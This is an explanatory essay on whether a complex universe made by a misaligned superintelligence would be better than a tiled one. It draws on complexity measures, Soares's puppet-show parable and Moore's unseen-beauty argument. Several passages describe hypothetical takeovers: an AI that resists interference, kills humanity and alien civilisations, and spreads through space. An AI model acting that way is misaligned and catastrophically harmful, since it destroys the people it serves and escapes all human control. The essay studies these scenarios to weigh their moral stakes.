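# Would a complex universe made by a misaligned AI be worth more than a simple one?

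## The question and what "complexity" can mean in it

A misaligned superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans whose goals are not the ones its makers intended. Researchers who study the risk often imagine such a system taking control of the Earth, spreading through space and rearranging whatever matter it reaches to suit its goals. One possible result is a tiled universe, where all of that matter has become copies of a single pattern, such as a paperclip in the best-known version or a small cube of titanium in another. An AI with many peculiar goals might instead fill the galaxies with intricate structures, no two alike, that serve drives no human shares. The question is whether the intricate universe would be better than the tiled one if nothing in either served anything like human goals.

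The answer partly determines how bad an AI takeover would be. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Some people would not regret this. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad for AIs to take over and kill everyone, since humans need not be the last form of intelligent life.

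Sutton presumably does not have cubes in mind. In a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano summarized the view of people on Sutton's side. They think the picture of one pattern repeated forever is persuasive because it assumes, unrealistically, that whatever AIs create will be sterile and dull. If they are right that this assumption is unrealistic, a complex universe is more likely than a simple one, and the question is how much it would be worth.

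### Goals and final value

A terminal goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means. For the AI that makes cubes, the cubes are terminal, while mines, power stations, computers and its own survival are instrumental. The same activity can be terminal or instrumental. People delight in discovery, but, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another kind of mind could do all the same investigating without the delight.

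*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, examines the thesis that agents with very different goals would use some of the same means, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Using decision theory, Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires it has. If the broader thesis is right, the complex universe and the simple one begin in much the same way, with an AI that gathers matter and energy and resists interference, and differ in what the AI then builds.

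A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else. An AI's terminal goals don't determine what has final value, so it can pursue cubes for their own sake without the cubes being worth anything. Someone might reply that satisfying any agent's goals is good in itself. That would give both universes some value, but it would not favour the complex one, since the AI that makes cubes also gets what it wants.

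*Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, and "adventure and novelty", but not complexity. The closest entries are harmony and proportion "in objects contemplated", which implies that someone is contemplating them.

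An AI might have intricate goals that are not at all like ours. Stuart Armstrong defends a version of the orthogonality thesis, formalised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that an artificial agent's final goals and its intelligence are independent of each other. According to Arbital, this allows for AIs with arbitrarily complicated goals as well as for paperclip-makers. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how training might lead to complicated goals in Sable, the fictional AI in their book. Training rewards Sable for success at hard problems, and along the way it picks up the habits of seeking knowledge and skill, probing the edges of every problem, and never wasting a scarce resource. Those habits then develop into preferences that nobody intended and that are not very human.

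A goal can be as complex as ours and have nothing in common with it. Soares calls the futures humans want a "very narrow and low-dimensional band" among those that minds could want. His claim is about which goals are possible, not how likely training is to produce them. In the same comments, Christiano thinks there is a fair chance that an AI would care at least slightly about what weaker agents want.

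### Three strings of a million bits

*Complexity based moral values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that people seem to base their morality on some ill-defined, intuitive notion of complexity. In the discussion, a reader asked for a definition. The idea's defender had already conceded that nobody considers an entirely random thing complex, which rules out the most familiar mathematical measure of complexity.

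The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If U is a standard universal computer and x a string of bits, then

K(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

Choosing a different computer changes the figure by at most a constant, because any universal computer can simulate any other. The physicist Charles Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* (1994) puts the bits needed for the simulation at typically a few thousand, which hardly matters for strings of a million bits.

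The first string is all zeros. A program that prints "0" a million times will produce it, and specifying the number one million takes only about 20 bits. The second records a million flips of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. This is because there are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^999,990 programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program. The third is the output of a short program that runs for a very long time. Bennett's example is the second million digits of pi (in binary, to match the others), which look random, although a few lines of code can compute pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million.

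The coin flips have by far the highest Kolmogorov complexity, at about a million bits. The other two strings both have very low complexity, even though one is just repetition and the other took a lot of computation to produce.

Bennett's alternative is logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description. The running time of the shortest program alone would be an unstable measure, because a program a few bits longer might run much faster. So in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Bennett treats a program as a hypothesis about where the object came from, and each unnecessary bit in it as an ad hoc assumption.

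The zeros are shallow because their short program is also fast. The coin flips are shallow too, because a program that lists them runs quickly and cannot be compressed, so we have no reason to doubt that they arose quickly. A program that lists the third string is just as fast, but it is nearly a million bits long when a few hundred or a few thousand would be enough. If we took it as the string's origin, we would have to accept a coincidence of almost a million coin flips. The string is deep unless some other program for it is both short and fast.

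| String | Shortest program | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | "Print 0 a million times" | Very low | Low |
| Coin flips | A listing of the string | Highest, about a million bits | Low |
| Output of a long computation | A rule, a start and a stopping point | Low | Highest |

Pi is useful for explaining depth but isn't a good example of it, because nobody has proved its digits deep and modern methods compute them quickly. Bennett gives a method for generating provably deep strings, but it would take so much time and memory that he calls it "utterly nonphysical".

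What "complexity is good" implies depends on the measure. Bennett notes that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a physical system's possible states closely tracks its entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. A universe that scores highest is therefore close to heat death, a uniform gas in which nothing happens any more, and anyone who valued Kolmogorov complexity for its own sake should prefer it. Depth fits better with what people seem to mean by complexity. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* takes up the physicist Sean Carroll's question of why the "interestingness" of physical systems rises, peaks and then falls, while entropy only rises. Bennett's depth follows the same pattern, rising while a system accumulates evidence of its history and falling once that evidence has decayed.

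So depth is a reasonable measure of organised complexity, meaning structure that is neither simple repetition nor noise, but it is a poor measure of worth. This is partly because copying an object barely changes its depth. Bennett imagines a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding a single bacterium raises the flask's organised complexity enormously, but its billions of descendants add little. The cubes are shallow, however many there are, because one cube is shallow. But a universe tiled with copies of one living planet would be about as deep as the planet. "Simple or complex?" covers two questions about a universe, how intricate its patterns are and how many different ones it has, and depth mostly measures the first.

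Unimpressive objects can also be deep. Bennett once told a conference about a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside the hotel. He said it was so unlikely to arise except as a by-product of something like biological evolution that it probably made the ground under it nearly as deep as the civilisation that brewed the beer. When asked how it compared with the Alhambra, he answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". An office paperclip is presumably deep for the same reason, and since copying an object adds little depth, a universe of paperclips might rank not far below the civilisation that designed the first one. Bennett also chose a structural measure precisely so that dead things such as fossils and corpses would count as deep, and he thought a flask of bacteria would still be pretty deep just after they had all died.

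A measure of computational sophistication also fails to pick out life or minds. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Stephen Wolfram compares the Earth, including its humans, with a planet of swirling patterns and concludes that their computations are equally sophisticated.

### Complex values and complex worlds

A second ambiguity is whether "complexity" refers to what an agent wants or to the world it makes. Yudkowsky's "complexity of value" refers to what an agent wants. He argues that for an AI to do the right thing without consulting humans further, its preferences must contain a large amount of data that no short rule can replace. Complexity in this sense is Kolmogorov complexity applied to a description of what is wanted.

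Complex values need not lead to a complex future, as the computer scientist Wei Dai showed in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one extra, a desire to fill the universe with what Dai called orgasmium. This is now more often called hedonium, and it means matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, usually imagined as many copies of one small mind. The alien's desire for it outweighs all his other values by orders of magnitude. While he has no means of acting on this desire, he seems like an ordinary person. If he hands his values to a superintelligence, the universe becomes hedonium, even though his values are as complex as ours.

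Humans may be a little like the alien. Wei Dai observed that most human desires do not scale well, so a person with a whole galaxy's resources would soon satisfy them. The few desires that do scale would then shape nearly everything. He added that this assumes values add up. If some value that does not scale multiplies the ones that do, leaving it out could ruin the result.

The replies to his post took up the opposite inference, from simple values to simple worlds. One reader thought it plainly false. The goal of having as many offspring as possible has led to the diversity of life, the goal of winning at Go has led to elaborate Go-playing programs, and an AI bent on hedonium would need intergalactic travel, nanotechnology, nuclear fusion and the means to defeat any civilisation in its way. Another reader answered with a short proof. Given a finite set of possible outcomes and a utility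 function (a rule that scores each of them), a simple program can check every outcome and pick the best. Therefore

K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of outcomes) + K(utility function) + a constant.

If the set and the scoring rule both have short descriptions, then so does the winner, however elaborate it looks.

Both readers were partly right, because the bound limits the program's length but not its running time. Someone in the thread gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. The theorem takes one line to state, but its known proofs are enormous. A short program that searches through all possible proofs would eventually print one, so a proof with low Kolmogorov complexity exists, though it may be deep. A simple goal can likewise lead to a deep world if the search for the best outcome is long and has no shortcut.

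In a third reply, a reader questioned whether all this machinery has worth in itself. If the AI had a magic button that turned everything into hedonium at once, it would never build the starships and fusion plants, because they were only instrumental. The reader suggested that human morality values the complexity of conscious minds and their societies, which is different from the complexity of technology built by unconscious optimisers. A more recent LessWrong post, *Paperclips can't fight back*, is more hopeful about the means an AI would use. It argues that the competent pursuit of many different ultimate goals may spread intelligence through the universe and preserve individuality along the way. If so, even a simple goal could fill the universe with minds for as long as they were useful.

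### Three questions for every case

Arguments about the two universes tend to mix up three questions:

1. Is complexity good in itself?
2. Is it good only together with something else, such as a mind that experiences it?
3. Would the AI produce the good kind?

To test whether complexity is good in itself, one has to remove everything else that might make a universe valuable, as in Moore's beautiful world that nobody sees or Soares's universe of complex puppet shows with no audience. If people still prefer the intricate world, they are treating its complexity as having final value. If they prefer it only when it has observers, complexity may still matter a great deal, but as a multiplier. Suppose C is the complexity of a universe and M is the minds in it. If value is C + M, intricate structure improves even a universe without minds. If value is C × M, a universe without minds is worth nothing,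 however intricate it is, and a universe with minds gains from every increase in C. The two formulas are hard to tell apart in everyday life, because almost every intricate thing that people admire already has an observer.

Whether an AI would produce the good kind of complexity depends on what AIs will want and do, so answering the other two questions does not settle it. An AI might make noise, which has very high Kolmogorov complexity but no depth. It might make deep structure without minds, or build minds as tools and dismantle them when the work is done.

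The answers also depend on how much "human-like goals" covers. The term can refer narrowly to tastes, such as Soares's preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate, which he does not mind whether an AI shares. It can also refer more broadly to consciousness, the capacity to enjoy anything, care for others, and wishes such as that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds should find alien satisfaction in getting what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares judge futures by what they call cosmopolitan value, a standpoint that welcomes minds and ways of life very unlike ours. They expect a misaligned superintelligence to do badly even by that standard, partly because it may not be conscious and partly because most possible minds do not share the wish to let others flourish.

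If an AI's universe lacks only the narrow things, it could still hold thriving alien civilisations, and hardly anyone would prefer the cubes. If it also lacks the broad things, it contains only structure that nobody experiences, which is better than the cubes only if complexity is good in itself. An intermediate universe, with conscious minds but no concern for their welfare, could be worse than the cubes because those minds could suffer.

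## Soares's universe of complex puppet shows with no audience

In 2023 Soares wrote a parable against the idea that complexity would make an AI takeover acceptable. He and Yudkowsky reprinted it in 2025, lightly edited, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. The parable includes a simple-minded AI for comparison, which makes "squiggles" in the original and titanium cubes in the reprint.

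The parable opens with two AI engineers talking while one of them turns up the computing power on a program that predicts text. This engineer doubts that the AI will be monomaniacal. The other replies that humans would look monomaniacal to a maker of titanium cubes, because they would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and never decide they had enough to spare one for cubes. The lives in those civilisations would look very different to us but much the same to the cube-maker. The first engineer then suggests that the implausible part may be that the AI's values will be simple. Complex values would be good news to this engineer, who values complexity and "things achieving complex goals".

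At that moment the program becomes superintelligent. It burns humanity and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, pulls the hydrogen out of the sun, and spreads at nearly the speed of light, tearing apart other stars and killing the young alien civilisations around them. Then it builds galaxies of puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances whose strange, exaggerated features satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. The AI never had feelings, and it doesn't stay to watch, because that would not be the most efficient way to get more shows. It has long since had itself dismantled by self-replicating probes, which now and then do computations like those of a mind but experience nothing. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, and many depend chaotically on small details of the surroundings, so Soares calls them "quite complex in the technical sense". He ends by asking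 whether this complexity makes it a happy tale.

### What the argument refutes

As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. If complexity is sufficient for value, every complex universe is good.
2. The puppet universe is complex.
3. Nothing in it is conscious, so nobody enjoys it or even sees it.
4. A universe like that is not good.
5. So complexity is not sufficient for value.

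Soares can stipulate that the universe is complex and that nobody is in it, because it is hypothetical. The rest of the argument depends on premise 4. He doesn't argue for that premise, and says in the original post that he is stating his position, not defending it. He relies on readers to imagine the puppet shows and agree with the premise.

The engineer also valued the achievement of complex goals, and Soares has an answer to that too, since the AI in his example fully satisfies its many drives. Preference utilitarians could count the shows as a success, because they hold that what matters is whether preferences are satisfied. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that on their view it should hardly matter whether the agent is conscious. But they would then have to give weight to the preferences of an unfeeling machine that no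 longer exists, and count the maker of cubes as equally successful.

If the engineer meant that complexity guarantees value, premise 4 refutes that claim with a single counterexample. It does not refute the weaker claim that complexity adds some value, because that claim compares two universes and Soares describes only one. Suppose a universe of flourishing civilisations is worth 100, the puppet shows 1 and the cubes 0. The puppet shows would then be bleak, even catastrophic, because 99 of the 100 would be lost, but they would still be better than the cubes.

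How much this comforts the engineer depends on the middle number. At 40, the complexity of an AI's values would be a real consolation, but at 1 it would hardly matter. Most readers of the parable probably conclude that the number is zero or close to it, but Soares gave them no cubes to compare the puppet shows with.

### How complex the puppets are

The condition that no two utterances are alike is very weak. The AI that makes titanium cubes could meet it by stamping a different serial number on each one, and nobody would think the cubes were better for it. A 74-bit number could distinguish ten thousand billion billion cubes, and a program a few lines long could print the numbers in order.

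Chaotic sensitivity sounds more impressive. A standard example is the rule that replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and so on, and never repeats. Starting from 0.3000001, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but the gap roughly doubles at each step, and after about 25 steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. If the puppets' utterances follow a rule of this kind, then

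K(all the shows) ≤ K(rule) + K(starting states) + K(number of steps) + a constant,

where K is again Kolmogorov complexity. The rule is short. If the starting states also have a short description (the first puppet starts at 0.3, the next at 0.31, and so on), then so does the whole galaxy of shows, however varied they look. They are like the digits of pi.

Soares says that the utterances depend on the puppets' surroundings, so perhaps each one starts from something like the jitter of nearby dust. A full description would then have to record the jitter, which makes the Kolmogorov complexity enormous. But all of that information is already in the starting state, and chaos only amplifies digits that were too small to notice, about one binary digit per step. The shows would be complex only in the way that a long record of coin flips is.

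The engineer could fairly object that Soares argues against only a trivial kind of complexity. Logical depth would be a better candidate, but it doesn't obviously help the engineer's case. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped, so like Bennett's beer-can pull-tab they may be fairly deep already. If they are not deep enough, Soares can add that the AI spent a million years computing the choreography, and the outcome would be no better.

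Other measures of structure would have the same problem. If unfeeling things can score highly on a measure, Soares can redesign his puppets to score highly too. If only things with minds can, the measure may give the right verdicts, but it does so by detecting minds. A commenter on the original post proposed a goal of this second kind, which was to perpetuate "interesting information" instead of complexity or fun. The commenter admitted that the idea still lacked a rigorous definition, but counted it as an advantage that "interesting" assumes somebody is there to appreciate the information.

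A richer measure could still be useful. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that consciousness arises naturally in any sufficiently complex and sophisticated mind. If so, Soares may not be free to stipulate probes that do mind-like computations but never experience anything. A universe with sophisticated enough machinery would contain minds whether or not its maker wanted them, though the puppets themselves could still experience nothing. Organised complexity of the right kind would then be a reliable sign of value without being what is valuable.

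The engineers' conversation raises a different problem with variety. All human civilisations look alike to the cube-maker, and the puppet shows would presumably look alike to a human after the first few hundred, even though every one is different. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the reprint against a mind that would "dominate and homogenize the universe", and the AI of the parable is plainly meant to be one. Yet its universe is homogeneous only if the differences between the shows don't count. Deciding which differences count requires values of some kind, which no measure of program length or running time can supply.

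### Whether an AI's universe would be sterile

In the comments on the 2023 post, Christiano mostly disputed a different question, whether an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. He also told Soares that the people Soares was arguing with would feel misunderstood, and named Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. Soares asked how Christiano would paraphrase their view.

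According to Christiano's paraphrase, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and from the human perspective it would be better if humans decided what became of the universe. Even so, humans should not make huge sacrifices to ensure this, or keep AIs as slaves forever. They would not want such treatment if the positions were reversed, and they have benefited from changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent. Thinking about paperclips can weaken this sympathy for AIs, but only because the example unrealistically assumes that what AIs make will be sterile. It loses its force if "paperclip" instead stands for something wildly strange that means nothing to humans but comes from "the same barrel" of arbitrary and diverse desires as their own.

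All of that is Christiano's account of what other people think. Speaking for himself, he said that the view is much more compelling to someone who accepts some analogy between the processes that shape human values and those that shape an AI's, and that Soares had not engaged with the analogy. He also said that letting AI take over would probably be a mistake even if it did not kill billions of people. In an earlier essay, which *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes, he disagreed with people who find it unrealistic that an AI would have preferences as uninteresting as paperclips. He thought they were comparing AIs to children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe maximising some strange analogue of profit. He guessed in that essay that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms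 would recover about a quarter of the expected value lost by failing to align it. He held this guess very loosely and said that more thought might move the figure to zero or to above 90%.

Soares called the paraphrase a fine summary and said that the argument from reversed positions was one of the pieces he had been missing. But he had meant the puppet parable as a fairly direct response to the point about the barrel. The parable replaces the paperclip with something intricate and alien that training happened to produce, and Soares thinks the example is still persuasive. Christiano replied that any persuasiveness comes from the AI's values still sounding silly and simple, which he took to be mostly deliberate exaggeration, and from the AI killing everyone along the way.

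Hanson and Sutton, as Christiano presents them, could accept every premise of Soares's argument, agree that the puppet universe would be worthless, and still say that nothing like it will happen, because imagining a universe gives no evidence of how likely it is. In an imagined speech in *Cosmopolitan value*, a reference entry on the subject, the speaker addresses a cosmopolitan who sees no harm in a paperclip maximiser and insists that they differ in their empirical predictions, not in how widely they care. If that is right, a parable can at most remove the assumption that an intricate universe *must* be a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect empty galaxies for reasons separate from the parable. They doubt that a superintelligence would be conscious or would want other minds to flourish.

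The engineer might also have meant that complex values could be good news because, with so many of them, some are likely to be decent. Christiano made a similar argument about kindness, by which he meant caring a little about whatever weaker agents happen to exist. He argued that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind, since there are more chances for kindness to arise. For illustration, suppose each preference independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. An AI with ten preferences then has about a 1% chance of having at least one kind preference, and an AI with a thousand has a 63% chance.

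Soares replied that an AI could "care" about weak agents in many ways, most of which would not leave them alive and well. He allowed that the argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand that such an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. Even if Christiano is right, an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to humans' welfare would presumably give them about a trillionth of its resources. Humans would have reason to be grateful for that, but there could still be puppet shows nearly everywhere else.

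### Changing one thing at a time

Christiano called the paperclip example an intuition pump. According to *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term in 1980, in a reply to John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett meant a device that provokes intuitions by varying a basic thought experiment. He liked using them himself, but he thought they were more tools of persuasion than of discovery and that people could abuse them.

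Soares describes only one version of this universe, and it differs from a good universe in several ways at once. It has no consciousness, no enjoyment and no audience, and it begins with a massacre, so it's hard to know which of these a reader is reacting to. Invented numbers help show which comparisons would be informative. Suppose cubes have a complexity, C, of 1 and puppet shows have a C of 3, and the minds present, M, count for 10 if there is a contented audience and 0 if there is nobody.

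| Universe | Complexity adds value (C + M) | Complexity multiplies value (C × M) | Only minds count (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, nobody there | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Puppet shows, nobody there | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubes, contented audience | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Puppet shows, contented audience | 13 | 30 | 10 |

The parable covers only the second row. Someone who thinks that complexity adds value gives that universe a 3, far enough below 13 that they could be as dismayed as Soares. Finding out what they think of complexity requires asking them to compare puppets with cubes, once without an audience and once with one.

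If a single conscious observer watched the shows with neither pleasure nor displeasure, a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, would see no improvement. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for its own sake would see a small gain. This variation separates being seen from being enjoyed, both of which are missing from Soares's parable.

Suppose the puppet shows had an observer who enjoyed them. Soares wrote in the original post that he would be delighted with AIs that could turn an empty gallery into one with somebody in it to appreciate the art, and that such a person "makes all the difference". He evidently thinks the viewer is necessary, but this doesn't tell us how much the art contributes. To find out, we can imagine a viewer who gets the same enjoyment from cubes. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes a similar case, a civilisation of conscious paperclip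 maximisers who take real satisfaction in each new paperclip, and says their desire need not be any less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch. If only satisfaction matters, the cube-lovers are exactly as well off as the lovers of puppet shows. Anyone who still prefers the universe with the shows must think that complexity is good when minds are present.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to lean towards the view that variety among minds has value beyond how well each mind is doing. They write that a diverse future civilisation might choose to create, with suitable safeguards, some minds that value neither variety nor sentience, because such minds could add something unique and interesting to the world. A mind that cares only about cubes would be a disaster if it ruled everything, but it might be welcome as one mind among many. That is hard to explain if variety has no such value.

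The puppets themselves could be conscious. There would still be no audience, but every puppet would feel what it was doing, and the value of the universe would depend almost entirely on what that felt like. A puppet that loved its dance would have a life worth something, but one that hated it and could not stop would be much worse than a cube. An AI indifferent to suffering might even use pain to steer the puppets' behaviour. The formula C × M also gives an odd result here. If the puppets' misery makes M equal to −10, the formula gives −10 for simple misery and −30 for intricate misery, and it isn't clear why intricate misery should be three times as bad. Perhaps complexity enriches good experiences without making bad ones worse.

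The AI itself could also be conscious and stay to watch. Another parable in Soares's post describes a spacefaring swarm with a sentient queen. Its drones tell the humans they meet that they would like to murder them and lay eggs in their corpses, and will trade only because the humans are too powerful to kill. When the humans ask whether sentient life doesn't naturally respect other sentient life, they are told "No", and that this is "a you thing". A universe run by such a queen would have a contented mind in it, so it wouldn't be worthless in the way the puppet universe is, but she would still have killed everyone else she was strong enough to kill.

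Removing the massacre from the parable means removing both the killing and the lost opportunity. Suppose the puppet shows begin in a galaxy where nothing has ever lived and which no living thing would ever have reached, so nobody dies or loses a future. Most of the horror disappears, and what remains is closer to indifference. This supports Christiano's diagnosis, at least of the horror. The horror could never have counted against complexity anyway, because the AI that makes cubes would kill the same people. The shows still seem worthless, but this judgement carries much less feeling than the one readers of the parable make.

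Suppose the same lifeless galaxy contained cubes instead of puppets. Neither version has victims or minds, and the two differ only in complexity. Anyone who prefers the puppets, even slightly, thinks complexity is worth something in itself. To be indifferent between them is to think it is worth nothing in itself, which is a stronger conclusion than Soares's argument establishes. The comparison uses a lifeless galaxy because, after a massacre, the puppets' human shape could seem an insult to the dead, and some people might prefer the cubes for that reason alone.

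Christiano also suspected that people dismiss the shows because they are silly, and Soares does call the puppets "mockeries". We can remove the silliness by imagining that the machines in the empty galaxy instead grow vast reefs of crystal by intricate rules over millions of years, or prove theorems that nobody will read. Some people who shrugged at the puppets will now feel that this activity is worthwhile and that it would be a pity to melt it all down into cubes. If they do, they may be responding to its complexity or to its beauty.

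## Moore's beautiful world that nobody sees

Philosophers disagreed about the value of unseen beauty long before anyone worried about AI. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick found that, leaving aside the qualities of human beings, nothing people commonly judge to be good seemed good apart from all consciousness and feeling. People do call scenery good because it is beautiful, but Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. He took the claim that beauty is objective to mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He granted that an artist may work without thinking of viewers, but he thought most people would agree on reflection that beauty is worth pursuing only so far as it contributes to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

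In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) held that it is rational to aim at producing beauty even if nobody could ever see it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds. One is as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers, the sea, trees, sunsets, stars and the moon in perfect proportion. The other is a single heap of filth, containing everything that disgusts us most. Nobody has ever lived in either world or could ever see it. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that someone who could choose between the two, and could achieve nothing better, would have a duty to produce the beautiful one.

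This empty world seems worth having, unlike the one in Soares's parable of the puppet shows, which seems worthless. If Moore is right about it, value does not require a mind. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about which things are good, not about whether goodness is objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore's view of what goodness is was close to Sidgwick's.

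Moore's two worlds are an imperfect analogy for an AI's intricate universe and a tiled one. Someone might prefer the beautiful world only because filth is bad, and titanium cubes aren't filthy. Moore's worlds also differ in beauty rather than complexity. A heap of rotting matter is at least as intricate as a mountain range, and probably has more logical depth, since living things produced most of it. A fairer test would compare the beautiful world with a world of cubes. Moore should still prefer the beautiful one, because he thinks its mere existence "adds something to the goodness of the whole", whether or not anyone enjoys it.

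### How little unseen beauty is worth

By the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore thinks unseen beauty adds almost no value. He ranks personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things as by far the greatest goods. He concedes to Sidgwick that the mere existence of beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of it. Later in the chapter, he says that beautiful material objects have "little or no" value in themselves.

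Let C now stand for the beauty of a world and M for the minds that appreciate it. Moore's position in 1903 was then roughly

value = εC + C × M,

where ε is a very small number. The second term reflects what he called the principle of organic unities, which is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A beautiful object is worth very little alone, and so is bare awareness, but the awareness of a beautiful object is worth a great deal.

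A misaligned superintelligence would work on such a large scale that even ε might matter. If an empty beautiful planet is worth a millionth as much as the same planet with people enjoying it, a hundred billion empty ones would be worth as much as a hundred thousand inhabited ones. That is still only a millionth of what they could have been worth with people on them. The comparison also assumes that the values of separate planets add up, which Moore's own principle does not guarantee.

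By 1912 Moore seems to have given up even the small value he had granted to unseen beauty. In a closing remark in *Ethics*, he writes that nothing seems to be intrinsically good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that nothing seems to be intrinsically bad without feeling. He doesn't argue for either claim. If he is right, the beautiful world and the heap of filth are both worth nothing, and so are intricate machinery and cubes in a universe with no conscious beings.

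He still thought complexity mattered. In the same remark he says that every intrinsic good seems to be a complex whole with a considerable variety of factors, and that pleasure by itself, however intense, could never be good. This requires that A, which is good, and B, which is worth nothing on its own, can together be worth more than A. Moore accepts this, though it seems obviously false, because the value B adds to a whole need not be the value it has alone. His view in 1912 therefore fits the formula C × M.

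### Much diversity under much unity

Anyone defending structure without minds needs to say which structures are good. Robert Nozick tried to do this in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is mostly its degree of organic unity. He used Moore's phrase in a different sense, to mean bringing diverse material into a tight unity. Wang (2007) explains in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* that organic unity increases with either the diversity of a thing's parts or how tightly they are unified, if the other stays the same. Unlike a heap, "which just lies there like a lump", a living body also does something to keep itself going.

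Kelly (2014) expresses the idea as a formula in *Value Monism, Richness, And Environmental Ethics*, R = U × V, where R is richness, U is unity and V is variety. A blank canvas scores low because it has unity but hardly any variety. So does a canvas of random specks, which has variety but hardly any unity. Some invented scores out of ten show how the formula would rank whole universes.

| Universe | Unity | Variety | Unity × variety | Kolmogorov complexity |
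|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium cubes | 10 | 1 | 10 | Lowest |
| Random noise | 1 | 10 | 10 | Highest |
| Rainforests | 6 | 8 | 48 | In between |
| Alien structures that share a few principles | 7 | 7 | 49 | In between |
| Alien structures with nothing in common | 2 | 9 | 18 | In between |

Noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, but it ranks near the bottom on Nozick's account because nothing ties its parts together. A rainforest ranks high because thousands of species depend on one another. Kelly thinks an ecosystem is less tightly unified than a single animal, though more varied in some respects. Kelly also thinks a drinks can on the forest floor spoils the ecosystem's unity, much as a heavy-metal guitar solo would spoil the *Ode to Joy*.

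On Moore's view, the value of the alien structures depends on the AI that builds them. If a few principles run through everything it builds, its universe could rival the rainforests. If it has hundreds of unrelated drives and builds something different for each, the result is closer to a jumble, although each item might be a fine organic unity in its own right. Either way, the alien structures are worth more than the cubes, even if nobody ever sees them.

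Kelly points out that the formula can't distinguish between things if variety is simply a lack of unity. Things are unified by sharing properties and varied by not sharing them, so V might just be 1/U, which would make the product 1 for everything. Kelly's solution, taken from Leibniz, is to multiply a thing's variety by the unity of the best law-like explanation of that variety. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ... is rich because one short rule, that each number is the sum of the two before it, explains infinitely many different numbers. The explanation must not be ad hoc, like saying that a novel is unified because every page has at least ten e's. It doesn't have to describe how the thing actually came about, since Kelly thinks the *Mona Lisa* would be just as rich if it had popped into existence by chance.

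Kelly's definition presumably counts some things as rich that it should not. The random number generator in an ordinary computer is a short rule whose output looks like coin flips. A screen of static from such a generator would be extraordinarily rich, while a screen of true noise that looks exactly like it would be nearly worthless. A chaotic puppet show with a short rule behind it would also score well. We could blur the picture before measuring it, though we would have to decide how much. Blurred static turns an even grey, while a blurred forest still has rivers and clearings.

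The evidence for Nozick's theory comes mostly from cases that involve minds. He observes that organic unity matches the order in which people value things, with people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks. He would have been more than happy if organic unity explained 90% of the variation in value, and thought that even 60% would be a significant start. But ranking these things by their capacity for experience would give almost the same order. The two explanations differ only on whether plants rank above rocks, and a mild preference for a mossy planet over a bare one is weak evidence.

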